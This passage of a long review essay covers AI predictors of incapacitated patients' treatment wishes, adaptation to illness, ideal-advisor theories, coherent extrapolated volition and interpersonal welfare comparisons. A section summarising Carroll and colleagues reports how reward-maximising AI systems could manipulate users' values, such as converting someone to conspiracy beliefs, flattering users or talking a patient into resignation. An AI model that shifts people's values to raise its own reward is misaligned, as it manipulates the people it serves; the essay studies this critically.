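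Participants accepted 65 of the agent's 75 proposals (86.7%). In nine of those 65 cases, the agent had proposed the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant switched to the agent's proposal. The agent had therefore predicted the original decision in 56 of the 75 cases (75%). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project to develop such a system, cites the 86.7% without this breakdown.

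Even the 75% is not clear evidence that personal information improved the agent's predictions. The first two scenarios described patients with a better outlook than the last three. By a count of the published decisions, a rule that proposed CPR for every user in the first two scenarios and no CPR in the rest would have matched 53 of the 75, compared with the agent's 56. This rule has the advantage of being chosen after the decisions were known, but 15 people are too few to show whether the agent really did better.

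The nine reversals may be improvements. Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's detailed reasons helped participants reflect, and someone who has overlooked an important fact should change their mind. But participants may instead have deferred to a fluent explanation. To find out which happened, researchers could show some participants equally fluent reasons for the opposite proposal, or ask everyone again a month later. Accuracy at predicting the original choice is the more relevant figure for judging a stand-in, because an unconscious patient cannot be persuaded.

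### What the tests leave unchecked

In all these studies, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what someone says while they can still be asked. Matching that answer is different from predicting what would be good for them later.

A person's choice about treatment may rest on a mistake. Only 9.3% of the older Swiss adults knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive CPR and go home. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. Even a model that predicted everyone's answer perfectly would therefore reproduce many choices that people might not have made with better information. People may also misjudge what a treatment is like. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports Taiwanese professionals saying that many people think of a feeding tube through the nose as routine, when it is extremely uncomfortable. The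 study's AI assistants improved 12 users' knowledge and their confidence in their decisions, but it did not test whether those decisions would suit the users once they were ill.

Preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. Suppose 30% of patients reverse a yes-or-no choice between the survey and the illness, and a predictor gets 70% of the original choices right. If the reversals are independent of the predictor's errors, its predictions match only 58% of the later choices. That total includes the 49% of cases where the predictor was right and the patient didn't switch, and the 9% where it was wrong and the patient did. Ahmad uses the term "frozen self" error for treating outdated values as current.

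Researchers cannot easily measure how large this problem is. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a 2024 review, points out that there is no correct answer to check a prediction against once a patient has lost capacity. Patients who die cannot say whether the decision was right, and Earp and colleagues warn that illness may have changed those who recover, so their answer may differ from the one they would have given before it. Hindsight may also affect the views of those who survived because of a treatment. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity and asking them again if they regain it. This would be a much better test than a survey of healthy people, though it would still miss everyone who never recovers.

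Even a stable and well-informed choice shows what someone wants, which may differ from what is good for them. Healthy people overestimate the harm of many lasting illnesses, so a predictor trained on their choices could recommend against treatment for patients who would have been glad of it. This might be a success under substituted judgment, but it would be a serious error under the best-interests standard. As Ahmad notes, doctors and relatives can reconsider a decision to treat, but wrongly withholding CPR is irreversible. Two predictors that are both right 70% of the time could therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on which errors they make.

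### Villiger's dilemma

Better data and models might solve some of these problems, but Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, thinks one would remain. He argues that even if an AI system were free of bias and technical error, and drew the right conclusions wherever the relevant data exist, it could not tell people what a transformative outcome is worth by their own values.

His main example is a P4 that advises someone on whether to have a child. It might have data showing that she watches many videos of babies, but it can't infer from this how she would value parenthood without a generalization, such as "people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more". The system has to learn that generalization from people who have become parents. Her own data only help it choose which of those people she resembles, so the value it predicts is really the value those parents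 place on parenthood.

The system could instead generalize from her life alone. Perhaps she has always got more out of the options she wrote about most warmly, and she writes warmly about parenthood. But those options were holidays, jobs and flats, and Villiger asks why her enthusiasm should predict the value of an experience she knows nothing about.

An AI prediction about a transformative outcome is based either on other people's values for that outcome or on the person's own values for other things. Villiger asks how anyone should decide when the two disagree. He thinks the same problem arises in major medical decisions, whose outcomes are often transformative.

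### If only accuracy matters

A doctor who wants to know how well a patient's life will go may not care whose values a prediction is based on, as long as it is correct. Anna, an invented patient, is unconscious after a stroke and will probably survive unable to walk or speak clearly. Her old emails describe depending on others as unbearable, but survivors of similar strokes rate their lives at 6 out of 10 on average. A prediction based on her own values for other things would therefore be lower than one based on other people's values for this outcome.

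The doctor can look for survivors who wrote about dependence as Anna did before their strokes. If they now rate their lives at 4 on average, then 4 is a better estimate for Anna than 6. If they also average 6, her emails are weak evidence of how she will fare, though they may be strong evidence of what she would have chosen. Either way, the estimate uses both kinds of evidence, and researchers can measure the conflict between them. Villiger could fairly answer that the estimate still generalizes from other people, but so does the forecast that Anna will survive, and doctors do not reject it for that reason.

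The dilemma therefore shows where a prediction comes from, but not that it is wrong. Villiger gives separate reasons to doubt the accuracy of such predictions. One is that people's utility scales cannot be translated into one another without reference points, which seem not to exist. Ratings in words avoid this problem but are imprecise, since two people may mean different things by "liked". He also says that the data needed to predict values often do not exist.

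This last point is the most serious problem for predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak. The Swiss models and the simple coma rule were based on answers from people imagining a state, most of whom had never been in it. They therefore lack the evidence that Villiger's argument allows them to use, which is how other people value the outcome after living through it. Researchers could collect such ratings from stroke survivors who can communicate, but not from people in a permanent coma or in the last stage of dementia.

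Villiger considers the objection that only accuracy matters. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the predicted values are correct, but replies that the person choosing would still be estranged from the self the experience will create. He doubts that chatting with a digital copy of that self would help. Like Paul's demand for authenticity, this estrangement matters to someone planning their own life but not to Anna's doctor.

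His other reply does apply to the doctor. A stroke may change what Anna cares about, so a perfect system might predict that her life afterwards will be a 6 by her new values and a 2 by her old ones. Villiger argues that how much weight to give each set of values is a moral question, which no prediction can answer. The doctor would still have to decide which of the two accurate numbers measures Anna's welfare.

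## Which judgement counts when an experience changes the person

When health systems decide whose ratings of an illness to use, they face a choice like the one between Anna's rating of 6 by her new values and her rating of 2 by her old ones.

### Patients' values or the public's

Researchers who ask the public to value illnesses often describe them using the EQ-5D, a questionnaire covering mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) examines the alternative of asking people to value their own current health.

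The choice between patients' and outsiders' judgements affects which treatments look worthwhile, and using patients' own values does not always favour spending more on their care. The dialysis scores given earlier, 0.56 from patients and 0.39 from outsiders, illustrate this.

| Benefit of treatment | With patients' score | With outsiders' score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years of life on dialysis | 5.6 healthy years | 3.9 healthy years |
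| Ten years in full health instead of on dialysis | 4.4 healthy years | 6.1 healthy years |

Patients' scores strengthen the case for keeping people alive on dialysis but weaken the case for a transplant that would free them from it.

The choice of whose judgement to use also affects which kinds of illness take priority. In an American comparison that Brazier and colleagues describe, self-care and pain mattered most when the public valued imagined health states, while usual activities mattered most when about 74,000 patients rated their own health. In a large Swedish survey, anxiety and depression had the greatest effect on how people valued their own health.

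The main argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for health care. That is a reason to let taxpayers decide how much to spend on kidney failure, but paying for dialysis doesn't help them judge how well dialysis patients live.

The argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like. But in a time trade-off they have to compare it with full health, which someone who has had arthritis for decades may barely remember. Brazier and colleagues think this could be as hard as imagining illness is for a healthy person. The sickest people are also the hardest to survey. Only 0.1% of the roughly 46,000 people in the Swedish data reported the worst level of mobility, and it would be cruel to ask dying patients how many years they would trade for a recovery they cannot have.

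As a compromise, researchers could tell members of the public how patients live and adapt before asking for their values. This should correct mistakes such as picturing the onset of an illness instead of the years that follow, but it would not remove disagreements that come from caring about different things. Suppose a man with a damaged knee gives up football and comes to love swimming. A keen footballer could know exactly how content the swimmer is and still regard the damaged knee as a terrible loss, without either of them being wrong about the facts.

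### Welcome adaptation and resignation

One reason to distrust the swimmer's view is that he may only have talked himself out of wanting what he cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book on this subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster used "adaptive preferences" to mean wants that shrink to fit the available options without the person intending it. He contrasted them with wants that people change deliberately, as when someone works at enjoying a quieter life.

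Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen were more concerned with injustice. A woman who has grown up without schooling or legal rights may not want either, and a government that aimed only to satisfy her wants would then leave her without them. Nussbaum proposed judging people's situations partly by a list of central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and take part in political life. On that approach, the woman lacks something important even if she doesn't want it.

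Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, separates how well off someone is from what others owe them. Of two equally poor people, one happy and one miserable, the happy one is better off, though both may have the same claim to help. Jølstad accepts that some kinds of adaptation are bad for people on the whole, but argues that even those have the good effect of reducing suffering. Ignoring adaptation would also mean ignoring the extra suffering of people with depression or chronic pain, who rarely adapt.

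Looking at what has changed in the person helps separate welcome changes from the others. Jølstad cites a list by Menzel and colleagues that includes learning new skills, taking up different activities, revising one's goals, denying that anything is wrong, losing sight of what full health is like, and lowering one's expectations. Menzel and colleagues object to letting the last three influence how a health system distributes its resources.

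A doctor could check for some of these. Denial involves a false belief, so the doctor can compare what patients say about their condition with the medical facts. For lowered expectations, the doctor can describe a realistic improvement and see whether the patient wants it. A man who says that walking never mattered to him, then asks eagerly about a new operation, had probably resigned himself. Dialysis patients who would trade years of life for working kidneys pass this test despite their good moods, because they have not persuaded themselves that working kidneys don't matter.

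The test is less useful when the patient declines the improvement, because she may prefer the life she has built or may have given up hope so completely that the offer no longer appeals to her. Jølstad reports two arguments for favouring the first explanation. Polly Mitchell warns that dismissing patients' adapted values can amount to refusing to believe their testimony. Rosa Terlazzo argues that something can start out bad for a person and become good for them as they develop.

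### Advice from a fully informed self

If a person's view is limited both before and after the experience, a natural idea is to use the judgement of a version of that person with neither limitation. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning.

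Railton's wording has the informed self give advice. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, a post on the web forum LessWrong co-written by the user crazy88, explains why with an example. It may be good for someone going to the cinema to look up when the film starts. A fully informed version of her would not want to look it up, since she would already know, but she would advise her uninformed self to do so.

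For Anna, the adviser would have to know what her life was like before the stroke and what it is like after. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no adviser could do this properly. He thought that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as the person living it does. An adviser who had been a gardener, for example, could not experience the life of a monk who has known only his monastery, because not knowing anything else is part of the monk's life.

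The adviser might instead live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel had several objections to this amnesia model:

- Remembering the monk's contentment alongside hundreds of other lives could feel very different from being contented in the monastery, so the adviser might misjudge it.
- The process might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to a far richer existence might look at an ordinary human life as people look at severe brain damage, and conclude that its owner would be better off dead.

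Sobel also pointed out that the person changes over time, and so would the adviser. There would then be many advisers, who might give conflicting advice.

Connie Rosati doubted that such an adviser is coherent. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means either developing certain feelings or suppressing them. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change personality so completely that nobody would be left to prefer one over the other. Rosati added that even a coherent adviser might lack authority. Someone with no empathy may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of herself would want for her, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a dessert recommended by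 an imaginary chocolate-lover.

Among defenders, Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that a fully informed adviser is hard to imagine, and suggests replacing full information with everything the person is capable of knowing. This removes the need for impossible combinations of experience, but the monk's adviser might then know little more than the monk. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the point about authority by treating people's ideals of who they want to be as part of what already motivates them. An adviser who took those ideals into account would be less of a stranger to them.

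*Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, objects that he requires the adviser never to make a mistake, a standard no method of moral judgement could meet. It also summarizes a thesis by Anton Tupa, who argues that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it without taking the point of view of the person living it. This resembles the earlier case of Mary and the blankets. Allowing mistakes is a good answer to Sobel if the adviser is meant to guide decisions, since a doctor would welcome advice that was usually right.

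None of these replies resolves Anna's case, because her two ratings differ even when she has all the facts. An adviser who remembered both lives perfectly would still need some values to compare them, and would say 2 using Anna's old values and 6 using her new ones.

David Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* also discusses, raises the deeper difficulty that if people's wants make things good for them, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the wants they would have with better information. People keep a watch charged because it is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch displayed, a flat battery would do no harm. If the adviser instead tracks a good that does not depend on anybody's wants, that good determines which of Anna's ratings counts, and the adviser is only a way of finding out what it is.

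### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed that superintelligent AI pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that the AI would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings.

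The simplest case is a man who reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. An AI with a model of how he decides could separate his beliefs from his values, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the decision again. The corrected model would predict that he chooses water.

Anna's case is harder, because living with the effects of the stroke changes her beliefs and values together. An AI might be unable to add only the knowledge of what her new life is like, because that knowledge may come only from being changed by it. The LessWrong post considers whether Sobel's objections also undermine CEV, since the AI might have to extrapolate individuals before combining the results. It concludes that the answer depends on how the AI extrapolates. It also notes that philosophers such as Railton were defining what is good for a person, so a single clear counterexample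 could refute them, whereas CEV is a method for finding out what is good, so an approximately correct answer might be enough.

The post suggests a "parliament", an idea from Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and have them vote and trade with one another. Voting would combine their conflicting advice, and nobody would need amnesia, because each member would live only one life. crazy88 and the co-author think this avoids at least three of Sobel's four objections, though members used to a far richer existence might still judge an ordinary life worse than death. They admit that no member could compare all the lives from experience, and that the designers would have to choose the members carefully in case most paths led to madness. One reader asked why a vote should settle disagreements within a person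 when few people think it settles how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he did not want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would prefer to judge his possible future experiences by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he does not yet have. That gives the right answer about heroin, but if a healthy man judges his future on dialysis by his present values, the result depends on how much he happens to care now about the aims he would develop. If he cared nothing for them, he would rate that future low, however well his life went by his later standards. To trust the adapted patient and distrust the addict, the AI needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and extrapolation alone does not provide it.

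### Asking a digital copy

Suppose an AI system could make a digital copy of Anna before her stroke, put the copy through ten simulated years of living with the effects, and ask the copy how they had gone. If the copy were accurate, its answer would be far better evidence than averages from other survivors, because it would show what the life would be like for Anna in particular. But the copy would have changed too, so its rating would be the 6 that the doctor already has.

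*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) compares two histories that can lead an AI system to the same approval. In one, the system succeeds at a project and then changes its goals with full information. In the other, the project fails and someone erases the system's objection. The paper proposes an experiment that could help, in which researchers keep a copy of the system's earlier state and have both the earlier and later versions judge the same outcomes.

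In Anna's case, the preserved copy would read the other copy's diary of the ten years. If it then raised its rating from 2 to 6, the low rating had come mostly from ignorance. If it kept its rating at 2, the two copies would disagree about what matters, and the experiment would isolate that disagreement without resolving it.

Such copies might also be able to suffer. A simulation detailed enough to show how bad ten years of an illness are may have to contain someone who lives through them. For this reason, Yudkowsky wants the AI to use abstract models, but he writes that he has no good idea how to represent conscious experiences accurately without creating any.

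### Weighting the different selves

Another approach takes every self's values into account. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. On this view, the self making a decision should act for all of them, using a weighted average of the values they place on each outcome.

His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now values following rules slightly more than directing her own work. Police work would leave her little freedom, which would frustrate her as she is now. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to care more about conformity and enjoy the job.

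| | Value to Aneri now | Value to Aneri later, in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 |

Let *w* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her future self, ignoring the past. Then

value of joining the police = 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 7*w*

The conservation job is worth 5 however her present and future selves are weighted. If both selves count equally, the police job is worth 6.5 and she should take it. She should choose conservation only if her present self has more than 5/7 of the weight, or about 71%. The calculation makes sense only if both selves' values are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures together.

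He suggests three considerations for setting the weights. A past self who made sacrifices for the present one may deserve more weight. Selves connected to the present one by memories, beliefs and ways of thinking may also deserve more, an idea he takes from Derek Parfit. Selves who share the present self's values may also count for more.

Pettigrew designed this method for people making their own decisions, and it is harder to use for judging someone else's welfare. With equal weights, Anna's life after the stroke would be worth 4. But if a self counts for less the more it differs from the one deciding, a stroke that changed Anna greatly would give less weight to the judgement of the woman who has to live with it. That might be acceptable while Anna was planning her own future, but her doctor has no particular reason to judge her life from the earlier Anna's standpoint, and could just as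 well start from the later Anna's and discount the earlier.

The theory does help interpret people's testimony. Parents and patients often say they are glad about how things turned out, but this may not be evidence that the choice was right, as listeners may assume. Pettigrew shows why with two invented pills. Pill A makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes the diner hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. One menu offers Pill A followed by sorbet, and the other offers Pill B followed by chocolate ice cream.

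Suppose one menu offers Pill A followed by sorbet, and a second offers Pill B followed by chocolate. The pills change how much the diner values each dessert. After Pill A, sorbet is worth 8 and chocolate would have been worth 9. After Pill B, chocolate is worth −8 and sorbet would have been worth −9. Diners who choose the first menu will wish they had chocolate instead, while those who choose the second will be glad they don't have sorbet. The first menu is still better, because its dessert is worth more to the person who eats it. Similarly, a mother who says she would not swap her life for a childless one is judging both lives by her present values. Her judgement does not show how good a childless life would have been for the person she would have been without children.

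*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a similar puzzle about a person deciding whether to marry. If they marry, they will adopt standards that the marriage fails to meet, but if they stay single, they will relax their standards and wish they had married. Pettigrew holds that the regret is irrelevant and that the person should compare how much each life is worth to the self who would live it and to the self who is choosing now.

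The pills also pose a danger, because anyone who could hand them out could raise a diner's score from −8 to 8 without cooking anything better. An AI system that serves people for years may have a weaker form of this power.

### When the system changes the values it is judged by

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this situation. In the standard model of an AI system that learns from reward, the system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. A plan is then worth

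Σ *R*θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the system's action, and the sum runs over all the steps. The formula is incomplete until someone says which θ should do the scoring.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but as a believer he would score each at +100. Over three showings, the total is −300 by his original values and +300 by his final values. If he scores each showing by the values he holds at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximized this total would convert him.

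In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to be aligned with a person whose values change.

| Definition | Values that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards converting Bob |
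| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Rewards converting Bob even faster |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock values in, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out better values, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of the moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
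| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Rewards clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and Derek's problem can return |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished responses resembles final reward, because the raters judge after the response has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people. Final reward has the advantage that people often understand an experience better in hindsight, but it ignores any objections they had before the system removed them.

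Initial reward corresponds to learning a reward model once and then training a system against it. The system can still have an incentive to change people, even though their later values do not affect its score. Derek's starting values favour the life of a poet, so the system keeps pushing him to write, even when he has come to hate it and scores every step at −10. If Bob had been a believer when the system learned his values, it would keep him a believer, and would convert him back if he changed his mind.

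Scoring by the values someone would have developed anyway allows for those values to change over time. However, a person left alone may never develop better values. Derek, for example, might have kept dreaming of poetry all his life. A designer could instead give priority to a wiser set of values, and Carroll and colleagues place CEV in this category. Someone then has to decide which values are wiser, and pursuing those values can still turn the person into someone who rejects them.

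Looking only one step ahead prevents a system from planning a long persuasion campaign. It doesn't prevent influence that brings immediate reward, such as a clickbait headline that gets a click now and destroys the reader's trust later. Looking further ahead would let the system account for that lost trust, but it would also give the system time to gain reward from changing people. Carroll and colleagues consider cases in which one irreversible action switches a person from one set of values to another. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will take that action if the switch makes average real-time reward higher in the long run than it could otherwise be.

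The other two definitions restrict the system directly. Under constrained real-time reward, the system may not alter how the person's values develop. That rules out manipulation, but would also rule out much of what a good therapist or teacher does. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence only if every possible version of the person rates the result at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing plan would be better for one version without being worse for another. Bob's original self vetoes the conspiracy theories, so the system leaves him alone. But a version of Bob that only manipulation could produce could also veto anything helpful.

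The same model applies to an assistant for Anna. If the assistant were scored on her satisfaction at each moment, it could raise its score by helping her find work she can do from a wheelchair, or by persuading her that further speech therapy is pointless, so that she stops minding her slurred speech. Both might increase her ratings by the same amount, although the first is welcome adaptation and the second is resignation. ParetoUD could block both if the earlier Anna thought any life that depended on others was a defeat and saw the new work as accepting that defeat.

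Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the possible reward functions and exactly how its actions affect them, so poor data does not cause the problem. They also show that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can make the influence on Bob look desirable, which suggests that no formula based on the mathematics alone could always give the right answer. Their small, invented examples prove that each definition can fail but do not show how often it would. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose values are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

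### Judging the change itself

Some evidence suggests that real AI systems change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a study in which people had five-minute conversations with an AI over 28 days. The share who wanted to talk to AI about personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who wanted to talk to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These shifts are modest, and they don't show whether participants had learned something true about AI conversation or had only formed a habit.

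*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found the same ambiguity in people's moral judgements. Over several sessions, some participants became more consistent and based their decisions on fewer features of each case. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should use the later answers. Or they may have stopped considering all the information, in which case the earlier answers are better. A method that always used the latest data would make this choice without anyone noticing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related criticism of personalized assistants, which aim at the preferences they have inferred so far without accounting for how the user or society may change.

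Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that developers regulate how AI systems influence people's values over time, instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. They want changes in values to be coherent, based on accurate information, free from manipulation, and endorsed by people on reflection. The July version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses ParetoUD to argue that caution is not enough, since a rule that protects every possible set of values can end up recommending nothing.

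These requirements are sensible, but endorsement has to come from some version of the person. In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that when a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values changed. Asking beforehand has the opposite problem, because it lets the earlier self reject changes that the person might later have good reason to welcome.

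Some philosophers would instead look at how the change came about. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) uses Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. A person opts for a new life when they face the choice and make it their own, converts when someone else pushes them into new values, and drifts when they arrive by inertia. Ji worries that AI recommendations can make drifting feel like opting by presenting one future as the realistic or responsible one.

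This gives a reason to object to an assistant that talks Anna out of speech therapy, even if she is content afterwards, but it does not determine how well her life goes. Ji accepts that a life someone drifted into may become satisfying and that one they opted for may be painful. Anna did not choose her stroke, but her doctor cannot conclude from this that the 6 is less genuine than the 2.

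## Comparing welfare between people

Anna's doctor had only one patient to consider, but an AI system that helps run a clinic, or follows one policy with millions of users, often has to choose between what is better for one person and what is better for another. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone who cannot use a concert ticket and wants to give it to whichever friend would enjoy the music most. All the friends want the ticket, so knowing what each one prefers does not settle who should get it.

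### The same choices, a different total

Suppose a dialysis clinic can afford either evening sessions or a pain specialist. Ben works during the day and wants the evening sessions. Carla is often in pain and wants the specialist. Their rankings show only that they disagree. To advise the clinic, an AI system also needs to know whether Ben would gain more from evening sessions than Carla would from the specialist.

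Utility figures don't settle this, because more than one set of figures fits a person's choices. Suppose the system has learned that evening sessions are worth 10 to Ben and the specialist 4, while Carla's figures are 2 and 6. Evening sessions have the higher total, 12 against 10. Tripling Carla's figures, or adding 10 to each, would fit her choices just as well, but tripling them would put the specialist ahead, 22 to 16.

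| Carla's figures (evening, specialist) | Total with evening sessions | Total with specialist | Worse-off person with evening sessions | Worse-off person with specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Tripled: 6, 18 | 16 | 22 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 added: 12, 16 | 22 | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Tripling her figures gives the specialist the higher total. Adding 10 to them instead still gives evening sessions the higher total, but it changes which policy is better for the worse-off person.

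Carla's choices between gambles would show how large one difference in her utility is compared with another, but not which row is right. If no change is worth 0 to her in the first row, she should value evening sessions the same as a one-in-three chance of the specialist and otherwise no change, because a third of 6 is 2. She would make the same choice if her figures were tripled, because a third of 18 is 6. The third row also gives the same result if the value of no change rises to 10.

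Harsanyi points out that different moral theories require different comparisons. Utilitarians want the largest total welfare, so they need to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. Someone who follows John Rawls in giving priority to the worst off needs to compare people's levels of welfare.

A value learner that uses the Bradley–Terry formula makes this kind of comparison by default. The formula sets β to 1 for everyone, so the size of a person's scores depends on how consistently they choose. If Ben picks his favourite of two options 95% of the time and Carla picks hers 73% of the time, the learner scores Ben's options 3 points apart and Carla's 1 point apart. Carla may care just as much as Ben but choose less consistently because she is in pain.

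### In another person's shoes

Harsanyi's solution is for a judge to imagine having someone else's life, including that person's tastes. If Ben hates swimming and Carla loves it, he should not ask how he would enjoy her Saturday at the pool. He should ask how good it would be with her body, upbringing and love of swimming. Harsanyi writes the utility of person *i* in situation *A* as

*U*ᵢ(*A*) = *V*(*A*, *R*ᵢ)

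Here *R*ᵢ lists the psychological characteristics, arising from genes, education and experience, that make *i*'s utilities differ from other people's. The function *V* represents the psychological laws that turn a situation and those characteristics into a utility. Harsanyi assumes that these laws are the same for everyone, so two people with the same characteristics would get the same utility from the same situation.

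Comparisons of welfare between people depend heavily on this assumption. Carla might feel every pleasure and pain three times as strongly as Ben, and none of her choices would show it. Harsanyi's view allows for such a difference only if something in her genes, education or experience explains it. This requirement seems reasonable, and doctors assume something similar when they expect a painkiller that worked for earlier patients to work for the next one.

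As Harsanyi admits, nobody knows the true form of *V*. Judges have to use their own estimates, which will sometimes be badly wrong, especially about people from very different cultures. He replies that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. He was confident about the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life but less so about cases such as people who claim to love a very obscure kind of abstract art, where an outsider may be unable to tell whether they enjoy it or deceive themselves. The dialysis research suggests that he was too confident about calamities, since healthy people misjudged patients' moods by a wide margin.

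A developer could build a function of the same form as *V* by training one reward model on descriptions of both people and outcomes, but this alone would not put everyone on a common scale. If the model learned only from people's choices about their own lives, the developer could triple the scores of everyone like Carla, divide their β by three, and get exactly the same predictions.

Harsanyi therefore needs preferences between whole lives. Ben has to say whether he would prefer his own situation with his own tastes or Carla's situation with hers. Philosophers and economists call these "extended preferences". If everyone had the same extended preferences, including preferences over gambles between lives, these would put all those lives on one scale.

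### Sue Dean and Cleopatra

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that a judge may be unable to take on another person's traits and still be the same person. In his example, Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. She could perhaps have been a queen or a playwright, but if the time of someone's birth is essential to who they are, she could not have been born in the first century BC. The problem can also arise between people who live at the same time. Ben could hardly have had Carla's DNA and still been Ben, yet her DNA may affect how much pain she feels.

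Adler considers several ways around this. Sue could ignore those of Cleopatra's traits that she could not have had, but some of them might matter to Cleopatra's welfare. She could pretend to be Cleopatra, as an actor does, but people's preferences about fiction are a poor guide to welfare. Someone might prefer the story of a drug addict's ruin to that of a contented accountant because it is more dramatic. Or Sue could imagine having forgotten who she is, but she would then lack facts she needs for an informed judgement, such as whether her upbringing had distorted her preferences.

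Extended preferences can also go wrong by reflecting something other than welfare. A man who believes strongly in punishment might prefer being a criminal who goes to prison to being one who escapes it, although prison would make him worse off.

Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy, by which he means care and concern for the other person. Sue can care about Cleopatra without imagining that she is Cleopatra. She can ask whether, for Cleopatra's sake, she would prefer that Cleopatra die of a snakebite or spend the rest of her life in a Roman prison. Because Sue is concerned only with Cleopatra, her own views on punishment or good drama should not affect the answer.

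This works less well for comparing two people, because nobody can care only about Ben and only about Carla at the same time. For such cases, Adler asks the judge to decide directly which person is better off. This avoids the puzzle about identity, but it gives no method to a judge who doesn't already know how to compare Ben with Carla. Sympathy also doesn't supply missing experience, so Sue may care deeply about Cleopatra and still have little idea how bad a Roman prison was.

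### Disagreement about whose life is better

Greaves and Lederman (2016) think the puzzle about identity has a simpler answer, which they give in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. They borrow a case from the philosopher John Perry, who sees a trail of sugar in a supermarket and knows someone is making a mess, but doesn't realise it is him. Believing "I am making a mess" is different from believing "John Perry is making a mess". Similarly, Sue can have a preference about being Cleopatra without having one about the impossible situation in which Sue Dean and Cleopatra are the same woman. She doesn't need to forget who she is, because people can prefer things they know to be false, as when a patient who knows she will stay ill would still prefer to be well.

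Greaves and Lederman deny that extended preferences can explain how welfare compares between people, and they also reject Adler's alternative for this purpose. Someone who decides that Ben is better off than Carla forms a belief, and Greaves and Lederman ask whether preferences alone could make such a belief true.

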